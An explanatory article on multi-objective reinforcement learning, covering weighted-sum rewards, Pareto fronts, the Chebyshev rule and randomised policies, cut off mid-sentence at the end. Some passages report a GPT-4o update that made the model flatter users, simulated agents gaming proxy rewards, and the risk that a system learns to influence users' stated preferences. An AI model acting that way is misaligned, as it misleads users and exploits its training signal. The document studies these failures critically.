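# Weighted-sum rewards, separate moral objectives and the elicitation of trade-offs from users

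## What does it mean to reward an AI system for several things at once?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward. Engineers use this method for robots, power systems and water reservoirs, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training chatbots. Most of these applications have more than one goal. A reservoir operator wants to generate electricity, supply water to farmers and prevent floods, and doing better on one goal often means doing worse on another. The usual approach is to give each goal a fixed weight and add the weighted scores into a single reward. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning keep the scores separate and study what is lost when they are added.

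Chatbot training has the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models on a set of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes how the finished model behaves. The post gives no formula, but the phrase suggests some kind of weighted sum.

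### Reward, policy and return

A program that runs the heating and battery of a house is an example of what the literature calls an agent. At every step it observes a state (indoor temperature, weather forecast, how clean the grid's electricity is) and chooses an action, such as heating now or waiting. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A policy may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with probabilities over several actions.

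The system receives a reward after each action. The return is the total reward over one run, here one day. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Weather and chance make the return vary from run to run, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many runs.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, holds that a single numerical reward is enough to capture anything people mean by a goal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) argue against this "reward hypothesis" in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. On their reading, the hypothesis allows a problem to have several objectives but requires that they can always be converted into one. Someone would first have to find a formula that merges the objectives, then build a single reward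 whose sum over time matches that formula. They argue that either step can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

The alternative, a vector reward, is a list of numbers, one for each objective. The house controller might receive one number for comfort and one for low emissions at every step. The lists add up entry by entry, so the controller's return is also a list.

### The weighted sum

A list does not tell an algorithm which policy is better. For that it needs a utility function, a formula that turns the list into one number, and the simplest formula is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation:

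u = w₁·r₁ + … + wₘ·rₘ

Here r₁ to rₘ are the scores on the m objectives and w₁ to wₘ are the weights, which by convention are positive and add up to 1. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a speed bump. Its passenger has a bad back and little money and is in no hurry, so the weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. Braking scores (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) on those objectives, so its weighted sum is −0.04 + 0.2 + 0.84 = 1. Accelerating scores (5, −0.2, −1), which gives a weighted sum of 0, so the car should brake.

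A weight is how much one unit of an objective is worth relative to the others, so it depends on the unit. If comfort is rescaled from a 10-point to a 100-point score, its weight must shrink tenfold relative to the others to keep the same trade-off. A weighted sum fits well where real prices exist. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that produces several minerals, where the value of the output is the sum of each mineral's kilos times its price, so the prices serve as the weights.

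The formula is also popular because it lets designers use any standard algorithm. Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them over time gives the same total as adding first and weighting afterwards, so a designer can combine the rewards into one at every step and give that to the algorithm.

Few designers have a systematic basis for their weights. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the common practice, in which engineers guess a reward, train the agent, watch its behaviour, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. They object that this leaves the trade-off to engineers, when it should belong to the people who have to live with it. Using a single reward also hides the reasons for an agent's decisions. If a robot smashes a vase, a single-reward agent can report only that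 swerving would have scored, for instance, 3.451 points lower. With separate scores, the engineers could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. They could then discuss whether the estimate or the trade-off was wrong.

### A household with three plans

Suppose the house controller has three plans for a day, each with a known return on a scale where higher is better.

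| Plan | Comfort | Low emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 0 | 10 |

One plan Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. No plan in the table dominates any other. Comfort scores higher than Mixed on comfort (10 against 4) but lower on emissions (0 against 4). Green scores higher than Mixed on emissions but lower on comfort. Comfort and Green each have the single highest score on one objective, so neither dominates the other. Mixed would dominate a fourth plan that scored (3, 2), perhaps by heating with a window open, and nobody who cares only about these two objectives would have a reason to choose that plan.

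The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, in this case all three plans. It doesn't rank them, so the choice depends on the household. Many people would choose Mixed, since the other two plans each give up one objective entirely. Similarly, in the mining example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner prefers a site with some of both minerals because it partly satisfies two sets of clients.

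A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. For the household, it consists of Comfort and Green, because no choice of weights makes Mixed the best policy.

### Judging the average or judging each run

When results vary from run to run, a utility function alone does not determine a policy's worth, because it can be applied before or after averaging. The criterion called scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the returns across runs and then takes the utility of that average. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) takes the utility of each run's return and then averages those utilities.

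Suppose the controller runs either Comfort or Green each day, chosen by a coin toss that morning. Its average return is (5, 5). Suppose also that the household judges a pair of scores by multiplying them, so a zero for either score makes the result zero. This calculation is modelled on one by Roijers and colleagues.

| | Average return | Product, average criterion | Product, per-run criterion | Weights 0.7 and 0.3, either criterion |
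|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed every day | (4, 4) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 | 5 |

The coin toss wins 25 to 16 by the average criterion but scores zero by the per-run criterion, because each day's score is either 10 × 0 or 0 × 10.

The weighted sum in the last column avoids this conflict. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a Comfort day is worth 7 and a Green day 3, which averages 5. The average return of (5, 5) is also worth 5. This holds for any weights, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. The choice of criterion therefore matters only to someone who does not use a weighted sum.

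The right criterion depends on who bears the result and how often. Hayes and colleagues contrast two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so an early day makes up for a late one and the average matters. The other pays a fine for every late arrival, so each trip matters. A patient who will undergo a treatment once is in the second commuter's position. The per-run criterion is also harder to compute with, because standard algorithms split the value of a plan into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and a non-linear utility of the whole run does not split that way.

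Some harms occur before a run ends. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a per-step criterion, which applies the utility function to the rewards at each step and then sums the results. Their example is a small company that assigns three workers to toxic tasks. A high dose in one day injures a worker immediately, while the total dose over a month and low exposure over years each cause separate damage. They argue that an employer has to monitor all three timescales together and that existing methods optimise for only one at a time. The household has a mild version of this problem, since emissions matter mainly as a long-run total while a freezing night matters that night. With a weighted sum, the per-step criterion picks the same policy as the other criteria.

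### Three ways to get the objective wrong

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy an agent derives from it fails to satisfy the user's expectations. This can happen because an objective is missing or badly measured, or because the trade-off between objectives is wrong. These errors have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

A missing objective is one that people care about but the reward leaves out. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained an agent to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. Its reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger models learned to impose restrictions early, while intensive-care use was still low. That kept both illness and average restrictions down, but a real government might have faced unrest over rules with no visible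 reason. The household would have a similar problem if its heat pump ran loudly at night because nobody had listed noise as an objective.

A reward can include an objective but measure it with a number that may not track it. Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with average velocity in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. Smaller models merged, slowing the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Average velocity rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but average commute time also rose because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this error as a reward with two parts, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people want, s is a feature that merely earned approval in the training data, and α is the share of the reward that is sound. Optimisation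 can raise the total by increasing s while q falls.

The trade-off can be wrong in two ways. The simpler, and perhaps the milder, is that the objectives are right and properly measured but wrongly weighted. Of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested, five led to a drop in the true reward as models grew. Those five included only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, but four of the five with other faults. Nine cases are few, though, and one of the seemingly harmless weightings, in an Atari game, did lower the true reward once training ran long enough. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) also found that, in simulations of arm movement, weights on distance spanning three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference as long as the reward had no term for effort. Too large a weight on effort, however, made the simulated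 user fail the task.

Weights are still a crude way to control what a system learns. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that giving syntactic quality 60% of the reward lowered the syntactic score to 0.662, from 0.926 without that emphasis. If training always found the best policy for its reward, raising one weight while keeping the others in proportion could never lower the score on that objective. The drop therefore looks like a failure of training, and it will mislead a designer who reads the weights as a statement of priorities.

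A weighted sum can also be the wrong form of rule. Pan and colleagues have no category for this error, and their category of wrong weights assumes that the true reward is itself a weighted sum. If a household multiplies its two scores, or wants a minimum level of each (a threshold), better weights will not correct the error. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum is easy to implement but may fail to capture the intended behaviour.

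This error is easy to miss even in a careful procedure. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose building a reward in three steps, which happen to match the kinds of error. The designer identifies the fundamental objectives, finds measurable stand-ins for them, and then fits the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Shi and Knox assume a weighted sum throughout because it is easier to compute and interpret, because their geometric approach makes sense only for weights, and because a designer can put some non-linearity into the measures. But each question splits the range of weights that fit the earlier answers, so some weights remain possible whichever outcome the person chooses. The answers therefore can never contradict one another, even if the person's judgement doesn't follow a weighted sum, so the method can't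 detect this error.

Real failures mix these errors. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, such ratings can favour agreeable answers, which makes them a flawed measure of a good answer. OpenAI also thought the combined changes had weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, which is a problem with the weights.

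The first question is what fixed weights cannot express, however well chosen, and when that matters in practice. The second is whether elicitation, which means learning people's trade-offs by asking them or watching what they choose, makes the objective less wrong than an engineer's guess. Users' answers about comfort and emissions can correct the relative weights of the two, but users will not mention the noise of the heat pump unless a question allows them to. The answers may also be poor evidence. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a way to check a reward against a person's stated preferences, warns that the check can mislead designers if those preferences do not reflect what the person believes. Users might distort their answers to get their way, and a system rewarded according to those answers might learn to influence them.

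## Why can no choice of weights reach some of the best compromises?

On comfort and low emissions, the household's Comfort plan scores (10, 0), Mixed scores (4, 4) and Green scores (0, 10). If comfort gets a weight of w, low emissions gets the remaining 1 − w, and the weighted sums are:

- Comfort: 10w
- Mixed: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- Green: 10(1 − w)

Whatever the weights, the weighted sums for Comfort and Green add up to 10, so the larger of the two is at least 5. Mixed always scores 4, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum will never choose it.

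Tuning the weight more carefully does not help, because the house runs Green all day at a weight of 0.49 and Comfort all day at 0.51. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, lists both problems among the practical drawbacks of weighted sums: the agent misses balanced solutions, and a small change in the weights can cause a huge change in its policy. Changing the units does not help either, since rescaling a score has the same effect as changing its weight.

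### Where a straight line can touch

The general argument is geometric. If we plot each plan as a point, with comfort on the horizontal axis and low emissions on the vertical, then for a given choice of weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The ratio of the weights sets the line's slope, and higher sums correspond to parallel lines further up and to the right. Maximising the weighted sum therefore means moving the line outwards until it is about to lose contact with the last available plan, which is the plan those weights select. Every other plan lies on this line or behind it, and mathematicians call it a supporting line.

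No supporting line passes through Mixed. The segment from Comfort to Green passes through (5, 5), which is further out than Mixed at (4, 4), so any downward-sloping line through Mixed has Comfort, Green or both on its outer side.

Suppose z, a and b are outcomes, and some point between a and b, pa + (1 − p)b with p between 0 and 1, scores higher than z on every objective. For any weights, the weighted sum for this in-between point is p times the sum for a plus (1 − p) times the sum for b. This is an average of the two sums, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Since z scores below the average, it also scores below a or b. With three or more objectives, the in-between point may have to combine more than two outcomes, but the averaging step is the same. The proof does not require that the agent can produce the in-between point, though an agent that picks its plan at random can produce it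 on average.

If every weight is positive, though, the outcome with the largest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome dominates it. Any outcome that dominated it would have a larger sum. The decision theorist Bouyssou calls this a "folk theorem" of his field. The guarantee can fail if a weight is zero. For example, if comfort has a weight of 1 and emissions a weight of 0, a plan scoring (10, −3) ties with Comfort, even though Comfort dominates it.

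Bouyssou's companion "folk remark" is that the converse, that every Pareto-optimal outcome wins for some weights, can fail when the set of outcomes is not convex. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set, so it has no dents or gaps. For a convex set, every point on the Pareto front has a supporting line, although some points at its ends may need a weight of zero on one objective. The household's three separate points are not a convex set, and Mixed lies in the dent between the other two.

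Dents arise when a compromise scores lower than a proportional mix of the extremes. Mixed might score (4, 4) instead of (5, 5) because the heat pump wastes energy whenever it switches modes. In the mining example from Roijers and colleagues, the site with both minerals has less ore in total than the sites with only one.

### What the weights do cover

Each plan's weighted sum is a straight-line function of w. As w goes from 0 to 1, Comfort's line rises from 0 to 10, Green's falls from 10 to 0, and Mixed's stays flat at 4. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest weighted sum follows the upper edge of these lines, which is V-shaped with its lowest point at a height of 5, where w = 0.5. Green forms the edge for weights below 0.5 and Comfort for those above, so these two plans make up the household's convex coverage set.

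A better compromise, scoring (6, 6), would rise above the V for weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so those weights would select it. A plan scoring exactly (5, 5) would touch the bottom of the V and tie with the other two at w = 0.5. Roijers and colleagues count such a plan as part of the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for at least one choice of weights. A convex coverage set can leave it out, because the other two plans do equally well at the only weight where it is best. For this reason, coverage sets can be much smaller than the full set of possibly optimal policies, as Hayes and colleagues note.

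A convex coverage set is useful when a weighted sum is the right formula but nobody knows the weights yet. If mineral prices change daily, the mine's owner can compute the set once and then pick the best policy each morning when the prices come in. If the owner's utility function isn't a weighted sum, the set may lack the policy the owner wants. The owner then needs a Pareto coverage set, which keeps one policy for every outcome on the Pareto front and can be too large to compute.

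Deschamps and colleagues point out that some authors use the names of the two sets interchangeably, even though their methods can only find a convex coverage set. A designer who mistakes this set for the full range of trade-offs could conclude that no compromise like Mixed exists.

### Equal steps in the weights, unequal steps in the outcomes

A common way to map a Pareto front is to run an algorithm many times with different weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes how this approach splits a problem with several objectives into many single-objective problems, where each list of weights targets its own region of the front. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) shows why evenly spaced weights, the natural choice, often give a poor spread of outcomes, even on a front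 without dents.

This happens because a weight fixes only the slope of the sliding line, which touches a smooth front where their slopes match. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long stretch, so a tiny change in weight moves the outcome a long way. A wide range of weights leads to almost the same outcome where the front bends sharply.

Suppose the house controller had a dial instead of three plans, and a comfort score of c allowed a low-emissions score of at most 10 − c²/10. This front bulges outwards, so weights can reach every point on it. If w is the weight on comfort and 1 − w the weight on low emissions, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives a comfort score of 5w/(1 − w), up to the maximum of 10.

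| Weight on comfort | Comfort | Low emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 10 | 0 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.6 points of comfort, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2.5. The last four of the eleven settings give the same outcome. Evenly spaced comfort scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 require weights of about 0, 0.29, 0.44, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67. A household that sets the weight at 0.7, meaning "mostly comfort, but some attention to emissions", would get the highest possible comfort and the lowest possible score on emissions.

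Das and Dennis later devised normal boundary intersection, a method that spaces the outcomes instead of the weights. It takes evenly spaced points between the best outcomes for each objective and searches outwards from each one. In MIT lecture notes, de Weck and Willcox describe the resulting spread as "remarkably even". They also warn that on a front with a deep enough dent, some points may not be Pareto-optimal, so the user has to filter them out.

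### Minimising the largest shortfall

A different formula can reach Mixed. The Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point that combines the best available score on each objective. For the household this is (10, 10), which no plan achieves. The rule takes a plan's shortfall from the ideal on each objective, multiplies it by that objective's weight, and keeps only the largest result. The best plan is the one for which this number is smallest:

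minimise max(w₁·|z₁ − r₁|, …, wₘ·|zₘ − rₘ|)

Here z₁ to zₘ are the ideal scores and r₁ to rₘ are the plan's scores. With equal weights of 0.5, the household's plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Weighted shortfall on comfort | Weighted shortfall on emissions | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Green | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Mixed wins, but only when the weight on comfort is between 0.375 and 0.625. Above that range the rule selects Comfort, and below it the rule selects Green.

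In the diagram, outcomes that are equally good under this rule form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line. The search starts at the ideal point and moves the corner down and to the left until it touches an outcome. The corner fits into dents, so it can reach outcomes there that a straight line would miss.

*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* gives the general result that every point on a Pareto front is the best under the Chebyshev rule for some choice of weights, provided the ideal point is suitably placed. The proof is short if the ideal point is strictly better than the chosen point on every objective. If each weight is inversely proportional to the chosen point's shortfall on that objective, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Any outcome with a smaller largest weighted shortfall would then be closer to the ideal on every objective, so it would dominate the chosen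 point, which is impossible for a point on the front.

The Chebyshev rule also has a weakness, because it ignores everything except the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, a plan scoring (4, 7) ties with Mixed at 3 even though it dominates Mixed. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a tiny fraction of the total weighted shortfall, which breaks such ties in favour of the better plan. A plan scoring (3.9, 9) is a harder case. Its largest weighted shortfall is 3.05, so the rule ranks it below Mixed, although it scores only 0.1 points lower on comfort and 5 points higher on emissions. Few households would agree with that ranking. The rule can reach every compromise on the front, but someone still has to decide whether its rankings match what people want.

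### Why the rule is harder to use in reinforcement learning

So far the returns of the plans were known in advance. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover them, and most algorithms do so by adding up rewards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. The estimate is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate a little towards this target:

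reward just received + γ × best estimate for the next state

This applies the Bellman equation. As Dornheim notes, the update assumes additive rewards, and a weighted sum satisfies that assumption.

Under the Chebyshev rule, the scores of individual steps don't necessarily add up to the score of the total return. Roijers and colleagues show this with a run of two steps that earn (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. The ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and the tie-breaking fraction is 0.01. The run's total return is (3, 3), which matches the ideal and scores 0. If the algorithm scores each step separately, each loses 1.5 for its weighted shortfall and 0.015 for the tie-breaker, so the two scores add up to −3.03. An agent trained on those step-by-step scores would treat a perfect run as a poor one.

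A second difficulty is that the best action can depend on what the agent has already collected. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a simpler non-linear rule, in which a run's utility is the smaller of its two totals. The agent reaches a state in which one action yields (4, 4) and the other yields (0, 5).

| Collected so far | After taking (4, 4) | After taking (0, 5) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
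| (5, 0) | (9, 4), utility 4 | (5, 5), utility 5 | (0, 5) |
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), utility 7 | (3, 8), utility 3 | (4, 4) |

A policy that looks only at the current state must act the same way in both rows, so it gets one of them wrong. The designer can fix this by including the rewards collected so far in the state, but the algorithm then has many more states to learn. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that serves two clients, where utility is the number of deliveries to the client served less. The truck has to keep track of past deliveries, because always choosing the same client leaves the other with nothing.

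If engineers have a complete model of the environment, they can avoid the Bellman equation. Roijers and colleagues describe a linear programming method by Perny and Weng that can find any policy on the Pareto front by using the Chebyshev rule. Without such a model, engineers often keep a separate Q-learning estimate for each objective and apply the rule only when choosing an action. This keeps the estimates additive. But they cover only future rewards, so an agent halfway through a run ignores what it has already collected, and the method is not guaranteed to find a Pareto-optimal policy.

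### A comparison on two small problems

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested how much of the theoretical advantage holds in practice. They trained this kind of Q-learning agent with a weighted sum and with the Chebyshev rule. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many policies in a single run by storing a set of non-dominated returns for each state and action.

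Shah and Jeewa's first problem was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark. The agent steers a submarine towards one of several treasures. It loses one point per step, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. The true Pareto front has ten outcomes and a deep dent. They trained the two weighted methods with eleven settings each, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 steps per setting. They averaged all results over ten trials.

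| Method | Outcomes found, of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted-sum agent found only the two extremes, as the geometry predicts. Their discounted returns for treasure and time were (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). The Chebyshev agent found those two and usually a third at (1.96, −4.095). On the straight line between the extremes, a treasure score of 1.96 corresponds to a time score of about −1.4. The third outcome is well below that line, so no weighted sum could have selected it.

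Hypervolume, a common way to score a set of solutions, is the size of the region they dominate, measured from a deliberately poor reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the true hypervolume while missing eight of the ten outcomes, so a designer who looked only at hypervolume would barely notice the limit.

The Chebyshev result is weak given that the rule can in principle reach all ten outcomes. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the remaining settings either repeated outcomes already found or failed to converge on an optimal one. They also saw both weighted methods find solutions during training and later lose them. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist for each outcome. The even grid of eleven settings may not have contained those weights, or the Q-learning agent may have failed to find the best policy with them, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

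On the second problem, Four-Room, the Chebyshev rule did worse than the weighted sum. An agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal, and each kind is a separate objective. The true Pareto front is unknown. Shah and Jeewa used 64 weight settings for each method and trained for 800,000 steps. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more solutions (12 against 9 in the paper's results table, but 14 against 11 in its text). The weighted-sum solutions clustered around collecting red circles. Most of the Chebyshev solutions balanced green triangles against blue squares, and few scored highly on all three objectives.

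Shah and Jeewa suggest that many good outcomes in Four-Room lie outside any dent in the Pareto front, so a weighted sum can reach them. This is plausible but hard to check without knowing the true front. They recommend moving to methods that learn many policies at once, but their evidence comes only from Deep Sea Treasure. They could not run Pareto Q-learning in Four-Room because its table of stored returns would have had to cover too many combinations of state and action.

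Newer work tries to combine the Chebyshev rule with neural networks, which do not need such a table. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider grid games like Deep Sea Treasure too limited and instead offer a simulated city where an agent allocates resources to competing demands. They train a single network that takes the user's weights as an input, and they use a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule to approximate fronts with dents. They found that hypervolume alone hides some failures, so they also report how many of a network's solutions are non-dominated and how closely its behaviour follows changes in the weights. Because they designed some of the fronts to have dents, the benchmark can test whether an algorithm handles dents but cannot show how common they are in real cities.

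## Does the limit disappear if the agent may act at random?

The geometric argument assumed that Comfort, Mixed and Green were the household's only options. The controller has many more if it may choose between Comfort and Green at random each morning. Running Comfort with probability p and Green otherwise gives an average return of (10p, 10 − 10p), so the possible averages fill the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Any p between 0.4 and 0.6, including a fair coin's 0.5, beats Mixed on both objectives. Judged on averages, Mixed is therefore no longer on the Pareto front, and a weighted sum loses nothing by never selecting it.

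This reply applies well beyond the household example. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, the average discounted returns of all randomised policies form a convex set. Every policy on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some choice of weights.

### Why averages have no dents

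The shorter of their two proofs counts how often an agent takes each action in each state. Early steps count for more, because of discounting:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1. The average return on an objective is the sum, over all states and actions, of the frequency x(s, a) times the reward, divided by (1 − γ). Returns are therefore linear in the frequencies, so if the possible frequencies form a convex set, the possible returns do too.

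An agent can average the frequencies of two policies by following a mixture policy, which tosses a coin at the start of a run to pick one of the two and follows it to the end. Most algorithms, however, learn stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, so an earlier coin toss cannot affect them. Lu and colleagues rely on a 1983 theorem by Kallenberg, which guarantees that some stationary policy produces the same frequencies as the mixture. In each state, this stationary policy takes each action in the same proportion as the mixture does.

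Suppose a house has an 80% chance of being warm next hour if it is heated this hour, and a 20% chance if it is not. One policy always heats and another never does. For simplicity, the table gives long-run shares of hours without discounting.

| | Always heat | Never heat | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, heating | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Cold, heating | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Warm, waiting | 0% | 20% | 10% |
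| Cold, waiting | 0% | 80% | 40% |

In the last column, the house is warm in 50% of all hours, and it is both warm and being heated in 40% of all hours. The matching stationary policy therefore heats with probability 40/50 = 0.8 when the house is warm, and with probability 0.2 when it is cold. Its long-run shares are the same as those in the last column.

Lu and colleagues present their theorem as correcting a belief, more than a decade old, that the set of possible returns is not convex and that weights therefore miss part of the front. The disagreement is partly about which policies to count. Earlier researchers had already proved convexity for policies with memory and for mixtures of deterministic policies, and Lu and colleagues prove it for stationary policies that randomise. The front in Deep Sea Treasure still has a concave part if the agent must act deterministically.

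Other researchers now cite the theorem's convexity result as a reason to use weights. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) do so in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, where they train one network that turns a user's weights into a complete robot controller. The result applies only loosely to their robots. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and allows every stationary policy, whereas the robots move continuously and each controller draws its actions from a normal distribution. Such a distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent a coin toss between two very different movements.

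### The right weight leaves a tie

At a weight of 0.5, every coin toss between Comfort and Green scores the same as either policy alone. At 0.51, Comfort scores 5.1, the fair coin 5 and Green 4.9. A coin toss is therefore among the best policies only at 0.5, where an algorithm that maximizes the score could just as well run Comfort every day.

Lu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions that has the same difficulty. Three deterministic policies are on the front when returns are measured from the first state.

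| Weight on the first objective | Best return |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

The front consists of these three corners and the straight segments between them. The points between the corners need randomised policies, which are optimal only when the weight is 1/6 or 1/2. Lu and colleagues give two reasons why algorithms miss these policies. First, any problem with a single reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and most algorithms favour such policies. Second, a tiny error in the weight moves the result to a corner, and even the exact weight gives an arbitrary policy from those tied for optimal.

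The difficulty comes from the flat segments, and some problems have none. In linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering model, a system responds linearly to its controls, and penalties grow with the square of errors and effort. Weighted sums recover the whole Pareto front in this model without randomising. Changing the weights by a small amount ε changes the outcomes by at most a fixed multiple of ε, so a fine enough grid of weights comes close to every point on the front. The points may still be unevenly spaced, as Das and Dennis showed for curved fronts in general.

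### A bonus for randomness

Lu and colleagues propose an algorithm called CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), which bends the flat segments outwards. At every step it adds the same bonus to each objective: a strength α times the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities of the actions. It is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Because a mix of two actions earns a larger bonus than either action alone, each choice of weights now has a single best outcome. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to

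exp(weighted sum of the action's estimated returns / α)

Deschamps and colleagues describe CAPQL's policies as not stochastic, but this formula gives every action some chance.

If the household's daily choice of plan counts as a single action, the formula gives these average returns.

| Weight on comfort | No bonus | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | tie, from (10, 0) to (0, 10) | (5.0, 5.0) | (4.8, 4.8) |
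| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (8.8, 1.2) | (5.3, 4.4) |
| 0.6 | (10, 0) | (10.0, 0.0) | (8.3, 1.5) |

With α = 1 the household can use the weight to control how often Comfort runs, but it loses some of both scores, because the bonus makes the controller choose Mixed on about 15% of days at equal weights. With α = 0.1 it loses almost nothing, but small changes in the weight have large effects. To run Comfort on 70% of days, the household would have to set the weight at about 0.504. Lu and colleagues describe the same general trade-off, in which a small α stays closer to the original problem, while a large one makes training more stable but can lower performance.

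They tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with two to four objectives such as forward speed and low effort. Over five training runs per robot, it earned a higher average weighted return than the rival methods, though an α of 0.8 lowered the final result on one robot. Those scores show that CAPQL handles many weights well, but not that a user can get a particular compromise. Their small two-state example tests this more directly. Without the bonus, the learned estimates jumped between corners. With α = 0.5, they were nearly perfect and covered the whole front of the problem with the bonus included, not of the original problem.

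### A patrol that no fixed weights can teach

Ties also cause problems when a task sets minimum levels. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that patrols two regions with a centre between them. From the centre it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

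A weighted sum gives 1 point for each step in the centre, λ₁ points for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the region with that weight for good. If both weights equal 1, every step earns 1 point, so all policies tie, including those that never visit one of the regions.

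Equal weights of 1 are still right in the sense that the best score in the weighted problem, minus the required minimums, equals the best score in the constrained problem. In optimisation terms, there is no duality gap. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this is not enough, because the correct policy is only one of the tied policies, and finding it among them is as hard as solving the original task. They expect the problem to be widespread. A weighted problem always has a deterministic solution, while constrained problems often require a randomised one, and the two solutions can both be optimal at the same weights only if they tie.

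Their solution is to keep changing the weights while the agent works. After each period, the weight of a region changes as follows, and it never drops below zero:

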